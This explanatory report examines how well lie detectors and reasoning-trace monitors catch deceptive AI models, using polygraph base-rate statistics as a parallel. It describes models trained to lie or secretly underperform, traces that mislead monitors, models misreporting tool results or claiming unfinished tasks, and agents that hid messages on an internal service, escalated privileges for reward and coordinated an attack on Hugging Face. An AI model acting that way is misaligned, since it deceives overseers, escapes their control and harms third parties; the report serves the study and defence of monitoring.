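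OpenAI's researchers had run into similar problems with labels. In two sabotage tests, their monitors often flagged a model that had tried the sabotage and failed. These attempts were labeled innocent, so the correct flags counted as false positives. The researchers later filtered out some of these cases.

The critics also pointed out that only the outcome-property tests check for misconduct. The other two designs test whether a model reports what influenced its answer or writes out its steps. A model could do both reliably on maths problems and still leave out something it had a reason to hide. OpenAI says it is an open question how well its tests of ordinary reasoning predict real-world failures.

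*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require labelled misconduct. A language model rates whether a person could follow the trace and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Developers could use these ratings to see whether traces were becoming less informative from one model to the next. But the ratings measure how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say the method can't replace tests on models that are deliberately evasive.

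### Does the model know it is lying?

In *Did you lie?*, a June 2026 UK AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving tried to make sure that their test models were really lying. They defined a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. By this definition, many existing model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour, may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, a lie detector should find nothing.

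Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Asking the models doesn't settle the question, because they can confess falsely. Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for many of these organisms, gave false confessions in response to 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training. It claimed to have a hidden objective even though nobody had given it one.

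Mistakes in the answer key can also make labels wrong. One test treats a model as lying if it answers a question correctly in harmless contexts but incorrectly in a harmful one. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the test, that model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies.

Their own study had two parts. In the first, they prompted 31 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to lie about trivia. They asked each model only questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests it knew the truth. The prompts gave various reasons to lie, such as pressure, role play or a direct instruction. Half the prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

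In the second part, they trained 13 model organisms to lie, using two closely related Qwen models. One type believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it used the feminine "allée". When asked the user's gender, it reasoned in its trace that it knew the user was female but should deny knowing, and then did so. Other organisms secretly did badly at maths in English, made up citations about AI safety, or steered users away from recipes and hobbies that harm animals.

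To create each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and collected the base model's responses to them. A second model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers trained the base model on the edited responses without the instructions. They then questioned the organisms about their hidden behaviour and about similar things they had no reason to hide. For example, they asked the gender organism whether it knew the user's age.

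### Four detectors

The study compared a reasoning-trace monitor with three other detectors. The monitor, or "judge", was GPT-5.5 Pro. It read the tested model's trace and answer, but not any instructions to lie, and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.

Two of the others were probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a network's internal activity. The Apollo probe uses activity from the whole answer. The new Did-You-Lie probe is the most like a polygraph test, because it uses activity from the moment the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" For the fourth detector, the model is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie, and the detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

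The table shows balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance. The figures for the probes and the unrelated-questions classifier are medians. The judge's figures for prompted lies are its scores on the two Qwen models the researchers used to build the organisms.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-reading judge | 0.95 and 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
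| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better with more capable models, and the judge reached 0.98 or 0.99 on several of the strongest. The judge also appeared to depend heavily on the trace. It scored 0.85 on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same score on a general capability index but does not produce a separate reasoning trace. None of the models was told to hide its lies from someone reading the trace.

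Every detector did worse on the trained organisms. To find out why, Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, without training it to do so. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at about chance, so they seem to detect this type of lie poorly whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 with the prompted model, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the gender organisms.

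### Why the judge had an advantage

To confirm that an organism was lying, the researchers looked mainly in its reasoning trace for evidence that it believed something different from what it said. They removed responses whose traces gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. This selection favoured the judge, which read the same traces. Estimating a polygraph's accuracy from confessed suspects has a similar problem, because the cases the detector is most likely to get wrong are the least likely to enter the sample.

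Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method can already detect. They also looked for evidence of the beliefs beyond the original training tasks. On new questions that depended on the user's gender without asking about it, the organisms built on the newer Qwen model behaved as if they held the trained belief 78% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These checks make it more likely that the beliefs were real, but they don't add any test cases where the lie was missing from the trace.

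The judge's score of 0.82 therefore measures how well it did when the trace usually revealed the lie, not how often a monitor would catch a model that lied without writing about it. The score also can't show that reading traces is better than reading a network's internal activity, because the researchers used traces to choose the cases. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be correct answers scored against wrong labels.

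The figure's similarity to the roughly 80% that the National Research Council's polygraph medians imply at a balanced threshold means little. Both figures depend on how the researchers chose their cases, and they chose them in different ways.

Evidence from real incidents has a similar selection problem. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because they left a lot of evidence in traces and logs. Incidents that left little evidence would be less likely to be noticed.

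Cooney and colleagues also did not train any of the organisms to evade the detectors, and a model that learned to lie in some other way might be easier or harder to catch. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other methods.

### How fragile the threshold is

When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, they reported that it detected at least 96% of lies with a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying what appeared to be a mistake in the published code.

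The code was supposed to average the token scores within each honest response, tokens being the small pieces of text that a model processes, and then set a threshold that only 1% of those averages exceeded. Instead, it pooled the scores of all the individual tokens and took the threshold from those. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the same probe caught 73.2% of the lies in one of the original test sets, down from 96%.

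Tests on the trained organisms revealed another problem with thresholds. The researchers had set the Apollo probe's threshold using ordinary requests from a standard dataset, and it worked badly on questions about hidden behaviour. The probe's balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance, but its accuracy index (A), which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.75. Under the assumptions behind the National Research Council's hypothetical test, a probe with an A of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with a well-placed threshold.

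The judge also needs a threshold, and Cooney and colleagues chose a rating of 8 by judgement instead of tuning it on test data. A developer who used the judge on another kind of conversation couldn't assume that it would make errors at the same rate.

### When the monitor misreads the evidence

A monitor can also reach the wrong conclusion even when it has all the evidence it needs. In the hint tests, for example, it could simply flag every trace that mentions the hint and ends with the hinted answer, even if the model considered the hint and rejected it. OpenAI's researchers wrote examples by hand to check for this shortcut, and their monitor rarely misjudged them.

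The researchers found a different weakness while monitoring their own training runs. In a few cases, text in a model's final response misled the monitor. The text seemed designed to fool the reward model, a separate system that grades responses during training. It may have misled the monitor by accident, because both systems were judging the same text.

The trace itself can mislead a monitor in a similar way. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor that would have flagged a suspicious action may let it pass if the trace gives a harmless explanation. For example, an agent's deletion of a log file may look suspicious until the monitor reads in the trace that the agent is freeing up disk space.

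Traces can help monitors on average, as OpenAI found, and still mislead them when a model has written a false explanation. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests combining monitors that see different parts of the record. A developer could run one monitor on the actions alone and another on the full transcript, and ask a person to review any action that only the first monitor flags.

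## What happens when concealment is rare?

The probability that a model concealed something in a flagged trace depends on how common concealment is, as well as on the monitor's sensitivity and false positive rate. If concealment is rare enough, even a very accurate monitor will be wrong about most of the traces it flags. The same problem arises when US agencies use the polygraph to look for a handful of spies among thousands of employees.

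### From accuracy to predictive value

Suppose a detector with sensitivity s and false positive rate f examines N cases, and the base rate is b. On average, it flags s × b × N deceptive cases and f × (1 − b) × N honest ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

PPV = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

This is Bayes' theorem, with the flags divided into those that come from deceptive cases and those that come from honest ones. The National Research Council also used a second measure, the false positive index (FPI), which is the number of honest cases flagged for each deceptive case caught:

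FPI = f × (1 − b) / (s × b)

PPV = 1 / (1 + FPI)

With an index of 4, for example, one flag in five is correct.

The index is the product of f/s, which depends on the detector and its threshold, and (1 − b)/b, which is the number of honest cases for each deceptive one. The second ratio is 1 when half of all cases are deceptive and 999 when one in 1,000 is, so the same detector raises 999 times as many false alarms for each deceiver it catches when deception is that rare.

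### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. It assumed an accuracy index (A) of 0.90, which it thought was higher than the polygraph could achieve in the field.

| Threshold | Spies caught (of 10) | Loyal employees flagged | Guilty suspects caught (of 5,000) | Innocent suspects flagged |
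|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious (80% sensitivity) | 8 | 1,598 | 4,000 | 800 |
| Intermediate (50%) | 5 | 340 | 2,500 | 170 |
| Friendly (20%) | 2 | 39 | 1,000 | 19 |

At the suspicious threshold, about 16% of the honest people in each group fail the test. Among those who fail, 83% of the 4,800 suspects are guilty, but only 0.5% of the 1,606 employees are spies, so investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found.

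At the friendly threshold, only 41 employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. This setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, while passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph gave the Department of Energy "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats.

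In theory, an agency could find the best threshold by weighing the costs of the two errors. It should flag someone when their score is more likely to come from a deceiver than from an honest person by a factor of at least

(1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this factor is 999 if missing a spy and suspecting a loyal employee are equally bad, and about 10 if missing a spy is 100 times worse. Rarer targets require stronger evidence, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

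Several agencies seemed to have chosen "friendly" thresholds, which flag few people. The National Research Council cited a Department of Defense report on 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people (about 3%) reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. In the committee's example, a test that catches half the spies flags about 3.5% of the workforce. A programme that flags 3% would therefore be expected to miss more than half the spies, even with an A of 0.90.

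### Why the base rate matters more than accuracy

The National Research Council also calculated the false positive index for a range of tests and base rates. The figures below are for tests that catch half of all deceivers.

| Base rate | A = 0.60 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 545 | 411 | 232 | 70 |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 41 | 23 | 7.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
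| 1 in 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The base rate affects the index, the number of false alarms per deceiver caught, more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. Raising A from 0.60, which is only a little better than guessing, to 0.90 divides the index by about eight, while raising the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 divides it by about 1,000. The worst test in the table therefore gives far fewer false alarms per deceiver caught in a group where half are guilty than the best test gives when used to look for spies. With an A of 0.80 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, changing the threshold to lower the sensitivity from 80% to 20% only reduces the index from 452 to 104.

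A polygraph test that works well enough for police investigations may not work for employee screening, where far fewer of the people tested are guilty. Suppose a test has an A of 0.80 and 50% sensitivity. If half the suspects in an investigation are guilty, a suspect who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, an employee who fails the same test has about a 0.4% chance of being one.

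These calculations assume that the scores of honest and deceptive people follow bell curves of equal width. The committee warned against taking the exact numbers literally, but expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any realistic polygraph.

Even when concealment is rare, a detector's flags need not be mostly false. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with 50% sensitivity would have to flag only about one honest case in 2,000 for half of its flags to be correct. The committee thought the polygraph was far less accurate than this. A reasoning-trace monitor might come closer if it looks for something specific that honest agents rarely write, such as a plan to falsify a particular log.

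Testing fewer people doesn't necessarily make the results more reliable. In 2002, a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster recommended polygraph tests only for staff who could do the most damage, and said this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council replied that it would reduce their number but not the risk to each honest person tested. A failed test would be more convincing only if spies were more common in the selected group. Similarly, if a developer monitors only agents with access to sensitive systems, reviewers will have fewer flags to check, but the share that are correct will rise only if those agents conceal things more often than others do.

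### A million reasoning traces

Monitors now read very large numbers of traces. OpenAI says it monitors all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 traces, 100 of which conceal something, and catches 80% of those 100. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows the results for three false positive rates.

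| False positive rate | Concealing traces caught | Honest traces flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Improving the monitor's sensitivity would hardly change the last column. Even if the monitor caught all 100 concealing traces, only 1% of its flags would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%. Reducing the false positive rate would help much more, but the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 112,000 for 90% of the flags to be correct.

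Rates this low are hard to verify. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.01% of honest traces will usually flag none in a test of 1,000, and so will a monitor with a rate several times higher. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 30,000 independent traces known to be honest, because a monitor with a rate of 0.01% would have about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

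A monitor can therefore have excellent test results and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of concealing traces and correctly passes 90% of honest ones. If 10 traces in 10,000 conceal something, it will flag nine of them along with 999 honest traces, and 0.9% of its flags will be correct. OpenAI's g-mean² score for this monitor would be 0.81 at any base rate, so a reviewer can't use the score alone to judge how far to trust a flag.

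The flags still contain some information. In this example, a flagged trace is about nine times as likely to conceal something as a trace picked at random.

### Judging a trace or judging a model

In the spy calculation, each employee is a separate case, but one model can write millions of reasoning traces. A developer needs to judge a single trace when deciding whether to block an action, but can consider all of the model's traces together when deciding whether to keep using it.

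Suppose a model conceals the same thing in every task, and the monitor has a 20% chance of detecting it in each trace. If these chances are independent, the monitor's chance of detecting the concealment at least once in 20 traces is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or roughly 99%. On these assumptions, even a weak monitor can reliably expose a model that conceals something regularly.

The National Research Council was much less hopeful about repeated polygraph tests. Its committee thought that three tests under the FBI's protocol probably wouldn't have caught Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, before he did considerable damage, even if the tests had been spread over 15 years of spying and he hadn't tried to beat them. Developers can collect far more evidence about a model, and in much less time. They can also apply what they learn more widely. While catching one spy reveals little about his colleagues,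 a confirmed case of concealment in one copy of a model is evidence about every copy, because they all have the same parameters.

This advantage depends on the monitor's misses being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the monitor can recognise this type of concealment, and that it misses every instance if it can't. The chance of detection then stays near 20% however many traces it reads. In an intermediate case, there is a 50% chance that the monitor can't recognise the concealment, and otherwise a 40% chance of detection in each trace. The average for a single trace is still 20%, but the chance of detection over many traces can't exceed 50%.

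Misses sometimes share a cause. OpenAI tested its monitor for internal coding agents on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor read each transcript ten times and gave a rating of 3 or more in 97.6% of the 210 readings, though these covered only 21 separate cases. OpenAI then removed the relevant type of misconduct from the monitor's instructions to see how it would handle misconduct its designers hadn't anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases as at least severity 2, but it rated fewer than half as severity 3. Since human reviewers mainly looked at severity 3 and 4, they would probably not have seen many of these cases, and they could miss further examples of the same type for the same reason.

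The model can also be the common cause of repeated misses. In one of OpenAI's medical tests, GPT-5.5 was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. The traces that the monitor missed discussed the suggestion cautiously, sometimes raised the possibility that it was a trap, and didn't visibly cite it as evidence. OpenAI thought the monitor's judgement was reasonable given their contents. Having the monitor read more traces like these would produce more of the same misses.

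False alarms also accumulate. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest traces, and its errors are independent, an honest model has an 18% chance of at least one flag in 20 traces. After 500 traces, the chance is over 99%, so a single flag is almost no evidence that the model is concealing anything.

Counting flags across traces works better. Suppose again that a concealing model has a 20% chance of being flagged in each trace and an honest model has a 1% chance. Over 20 traces, the concealing model has a 93% chance of at least two flags, compared with 1.7% for the honest model. But false alarms can share a cause too, so an honest agent that works on fraud cases all day may trigger the monitor repeatedly.

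Counting flags is also less useful if the model conceals things only occasionally. Suppose one model wrote all the traces in the million-trace example. At a 1% false positive rate, it would receive about 10,079 flags, while a completely honest model would receive about 10,000. Chance typically moves such a total by about 100 in either direction, so the difference could easily go unnoticed. At a 0.01% false positive rate, the totals would be about 180 and 100, and chance would typically move them by only about 10. The developer could then see that something was wrong, provided it knew how many flags an honest model would receive.

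That comparison requires an honest model doing similar work, which may be hard to find. The base rate of concealing models is also hard to estimate, because a developer has only a few models, many of them closely related. An agency with 10,000 employees can at least estimate how many might be spies.

### How often do deployed models conceal things?

The base rate depends on what counts as deception. A National Research Council committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance had committed some minor security infraction. But the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history, and the committee thought the share of major threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. It could set only rough limits on that share, because nobody knew how many spies had escaped detection.

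The choice of target can even make false alarms count as successes. Of the first 2,000 people tested in the Department of Energy's programme, 85 reacted significantly, admitted minor infractions and were cleared. If the test was meant to detect spies, and none of the 85 was hiding anything worse, all of these results were false positives. The department's examiners seemed to count them as correct.

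For AI models, the highest published rates come from tests designed to measure deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a set of software engineering tasks, reports overall rates of 49.88% for "active" deception and 64.29% for "passive" deception across seven models. Rates varied greatly by model and type of task. GPT-5.5 scored 2.5% for active deception and 44.17% for passive deception, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.33% for active and 0% for passive.

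These figures don't show how often the models deceive people in ordinary use. They are closer to the base rate in the pool where half the suspects are guilty. At that base rate, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would be correct for 90% of the traces it flagged, compared with 0.9% when one trace in 1,000 conceals something.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from several traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. The comparison comes from the OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, who also measured misbehaviour in real use. They took about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and had another model read the reasoning traces and label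 the responses. The four most common kinds of deception were:

| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses |
|---|---|
| Presenting information as true although the trace indicates that it isn't | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 259 |
| Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 247 |
| Misreporting the output of tools or inventing results | 207 |

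A response could receive more than one of these labels, so the share with at least one was somewhere between about 0.3% and 1%. The sample excluded business customers, the company's Codex coding tool and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about agents doing long tasks.

These are rates of flags, and a flag rate is not a base rate. If r is the share of responses that the grader flags, then

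r = s × b + f × (1 − b), which gives b = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the first behaviour in the table, r is 0.322%. If the grader had 80% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true base rate would be about 0.28%. If the false positive rate were 0.32%, almost every flag would be a mistake and the base rate would be close to zero. If the grader made no false alarms but caught only 20% of cases, the base rate would be 1.6%. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show that small grader errors can change the estimate a lot. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, it suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives in this category.

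Williams and colleagues checked their graders beforehand, but acknowledged that detecting strategic deception often depends on the model's intent appearing in the trace. Their count would therefore exclude deception that doesn't appear there.

Rates can also change sharply from one model to the next. False reports about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. The researchers tried to forecast such changes by having the new model answer real messages from earlier conversations. For one behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a web search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

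More serious misconduct appears to be rarer. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 continue samples of its staff's real coding work in a simulated environment, and the monitor rated 0.01% of cases severity 3 and none at the highest level. According to IT Brief UK, an earlier OpenAI report covered five months of monitoring and tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but it could have missed incidents that no employee noticed.

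A falling flag rate is hard to interpret if the monitor may also be catching a smaller share of misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor. If nearly all the flags were correct, their number would halve if Astra misbehaved half as much or if the monitor caught half as large a share of its misbehaviour. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests weak evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

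The rarest and most serious behaviour may produce no flags to count. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Larger samples help only if the monitor can recognise the failure. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million independent traces and finds no scheming. If its sensitivity to scheming is 80%, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 trace in 2.7 million contains it. If the sensitivity is 1%, the limit is about 1 in 33,000. If schemers never reveal themselves in their traces, finding nothing sets no limit. One such possibility is that Astra might secretly underperform in tests, and OpenAI wrote that "we would likely be unable to catch it".

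## Does a test proved on known incidents work for screening?

Low base rates would make screening difficult even if the polygraph were as accurate with employees as with criminal suspects. The National Research Council thought it was almost certainly less accurate with employees. The good studies all concerned known incidents, and its committee concluded that generalising from them to screening "is not justified".

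### What changes without a known event

In a burglary investigation, the examiner's relevant question is about a particular act. In security screening, there is no known act to ask about, so the relevant question has to be broad, such as "Have you had any unauthorised foreign contacts?" This makes it much like a comparison question such as "Have you ever stolen anything?", which also covers anything the person may have done over many years. The more alike the two kinds of question are, the harder it is to tell a liar from an honest person.

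Examinees in screening may also be unsure whether they are guilty, unlike a burglar who is asked about a burglary he committed. The National Research Council gave the example of an employee who goes to the bathroom without turning on the secure screen saver of a classified computer. When an examiner asks about security violations, the employee has to decide whether the question covers this lapse before deciding whether to admit it.

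A denial is also hard to check in screening. If a suspect denies robbing a bank, investigators may later find the money, but if an employee denies ever having leaked a secret, there may be nothing to find, whether or not the denial is true. An agency therefore seldom learns which of the people it cleared were lying. According to the National Research Council, the federal agencies that screened staff didn't collect their results in a form anyone could use to estimate the test's accuracy.

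Testing job applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct. An agency may ask about past drug use because it wants to know whether the applicant will reveal classified information. The committee found no explicit theory connecting the two, so even a perfect test for past drug use would not show whether the applicant will leak secrets.

### The screening experiments

The National Research Council discussed seven screening studies in detail, of which only four met its minimum standards. Most were mock screening experiments, in which some participants commit a staged offence and the examiner asks general questions without knowing who did what.

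Barland, Honts and Barger reported three such experiments in 1989. In the first, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty participants. The examiners had used different questions and methods, so no single format explains the result. The second experiment compared one examination covering several issues with a series of examinations covering one issue each. Examiners caught more of the guilty but had little success working out which offence each person had committed. The third experiment retested some people from the first, which makes its results hard to interpret.

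The US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute then developed a more standardised method, the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. It covers two issues and uses directed-lie comparison questions. Examiners usually ask about each issue three times. In the one study of this test that met the committee's standards, it correctly classified about 85% of guilty participants and about 78% of innocent ones, for an accuracy index (A) of 0.90.

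The committee thought these figures were too favourable because of how the researchers handled false positives. The researchers had told guilty participants to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them, so the examiner knew that anyone who failed the test and didn't confess was innocent. The examiner could then ask these people what else might explain their reactions, and the researchers removed some of them from the study because of their answers. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove guilty people who had failed.

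Suppose 100 innocent people take the test and 30 fail. If the researchers drop 10 of those 30 from the sample, they will report that 70 of 90 innocent people passed, or 78%, when 70% actually did.

Handler, Nelson and Blalock (2008) reverse these figures in *A Focused Polygraph Technique for PCSOT and Law Enforcement Screening Programs*, reporting 85% correct for innocent people and 78% for guilty people, excluding inconclusive results. The average is the same, but 15% of innocent people would fail instead of 22%.

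The National Research Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's international airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and judged the charts by overall impression. The results implied an A of 0.81, well above chance but in the bottom quarter of the studies the committee analysed. The study didn't meet the committee's minimum standards. It also had an advantage over a search for spies, because convictions and bankruptcies leave public records.

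Mock screening is probably also easier than real screening, because participants who have just committed a staged offence on a researcher's instructions know exactly what they are hiding. The committee therefore expected real screening to be less accurate than these experiments suggest.

### Which answer was the lie?

In several of the experiments, examiners could tell that a person was lying but couldn't reliably tell which answer was the lie. The National Research Council considered this a direct contradiction of the polygraph's basic assumptions, because if lying causes the reaction, the strongest reaction should come at the lie. The evidence was mixed, however, since examiners did better at identifying the lie in two studies, including the Atlanta study.

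Suppose an employee has sold documents and also once took a classified file home by mistake. The test indicates deception, but the largest reaction comes at the question about handling files. The examiner asks about that, the employee admits the mistake, and the examiner is satisfied. The examiner misses the spying even though the test correctly indicated deception. The committee advised training examiners to treat a strong reaction as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions.

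Handler and colleagues, writing in the American Polygraph Association's journal, accept that screening tests can't identify exactly which question someone is lying on, and recommend judging the test as a whole. Under their rules, someone fails with a total score of −4 or lower, or a score of −3 or lower on either of the two relevant questions. To pass, they need a total of at least +4 and a positive score on both questions.

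Their main evidence is a comparison between the Test for Espionage and Sabotage and two versions of an older screening format. The figures exclude inconclusive results, which made up 20% to 23% of the tests.

| Test | Guilty people correctly identified | Innocent people correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Test for Espionage and Sabotage | 83% | 89% |
| Older format, probable-lie questions | 56% | 95% |
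| Older format, directed-lie questions | 59% | 95% |

In a replication, the newer test was right about 83% of guilty people and 98% of innocent people. The original study and this replication appear to be among those from which the National Research Council found researchers had removed some false positives, so the figures for innocent people are probably too high. That bias doesn't explain why the newer test caught so many more guilty people than the older test.

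Handler and colleagues also recommend asking about narrower subjects. In their example, an examiner asks a man on probation for a sexual offence, "Since your last polygraph test, did you drink any alcoholic beverages?" The question covers a limited period and an act the man will probably remember, and he knows whether the true answer is yes. They add that breaches of probation conditions are likely to be more common than new sexual offences.

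This is a reasonable way to deal with vague questions, but it works by making screening more like a specific-incident test, so it is less useful to an agency that doesn't know what its employees might be hiding. Judging the test as a whole also leaves the investigator without a lead, since a failed result shows only that something may be wrong.

US law makes a similar distinction. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraph tests to screen applicants or staff. It allows some tests when investigating a theft or similar loss, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. The Act doesn't cover government employers, so federal agencies can still screen.

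### Monitors with a named target

A specific-incident polygraph test has two advantages over screening. Investigators know that something happened, and they can ask about it precisely. A developer monitoring reasoning traces can have the second advantage without the first, by searching a million transcripts for one precisely defined kind of misconduct before anyone knows whether it has occurred.

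The monitor in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* works this way. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated network. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI counts it as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules prohibit, such as attacking the testing system. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and labels both the whole transcript and individual actions.

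This definition avoids several of the problems with polygraph screening. A reviewer can compare an action with the rules of the task without deciding what the model intended. The monitor also points the reviewer to the action that was the violation. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand. That test can't measure how often the monitor misses cheating that human readers would also miss, and AISI treats its results as minimum estimates. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time.

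The traces alone would have been a poor guide to the cheating, because models often didn't reason about it there. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thought that some of them might have misunderstood the rules, much as an employee may not know whether a forgotten screen saver counts as a security violation.

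### Monitors that look for anything wrong

A monitor with a narrow target will miss misconduct that nobody thought to define. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its trace monitoring to research work and gave the monitors a much broader list of targets: deception, cheating, reward hacking, taking data out of secure systems, evading safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. "Sabotage" is easier to define than "anything suspicious", but a monitor still has to classify an unusual action as sabotage or not.

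OpenAI's experience before the breach shows how hard that can be, even for people. Since May, its agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service meant for downloading software. Late that month, one team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board and probing the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, days before agents used the same method to coordinate the attack, the incident-response managers still hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

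Once OpenAI knew what had happened in the breach, it reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It says hindsight helped it detect more behaviour of the same kind. The reviews showed that agents had increasingly probed their computing environment during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model involved in the breach. In one case, a task required an agent to change the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward.

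This result is closer to a specific-incident test than to screening, because the investigators already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. The same applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, because OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after learning how the attack unfolded. Catching that attack in old transcripts is some evidence that the monitor works, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a new kind of attack.

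### What traces added to investigations

The most detailed outside study of the breach is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

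The reasoning helped explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked each of them to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. But they mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting a flag the wrong way, so they went to Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

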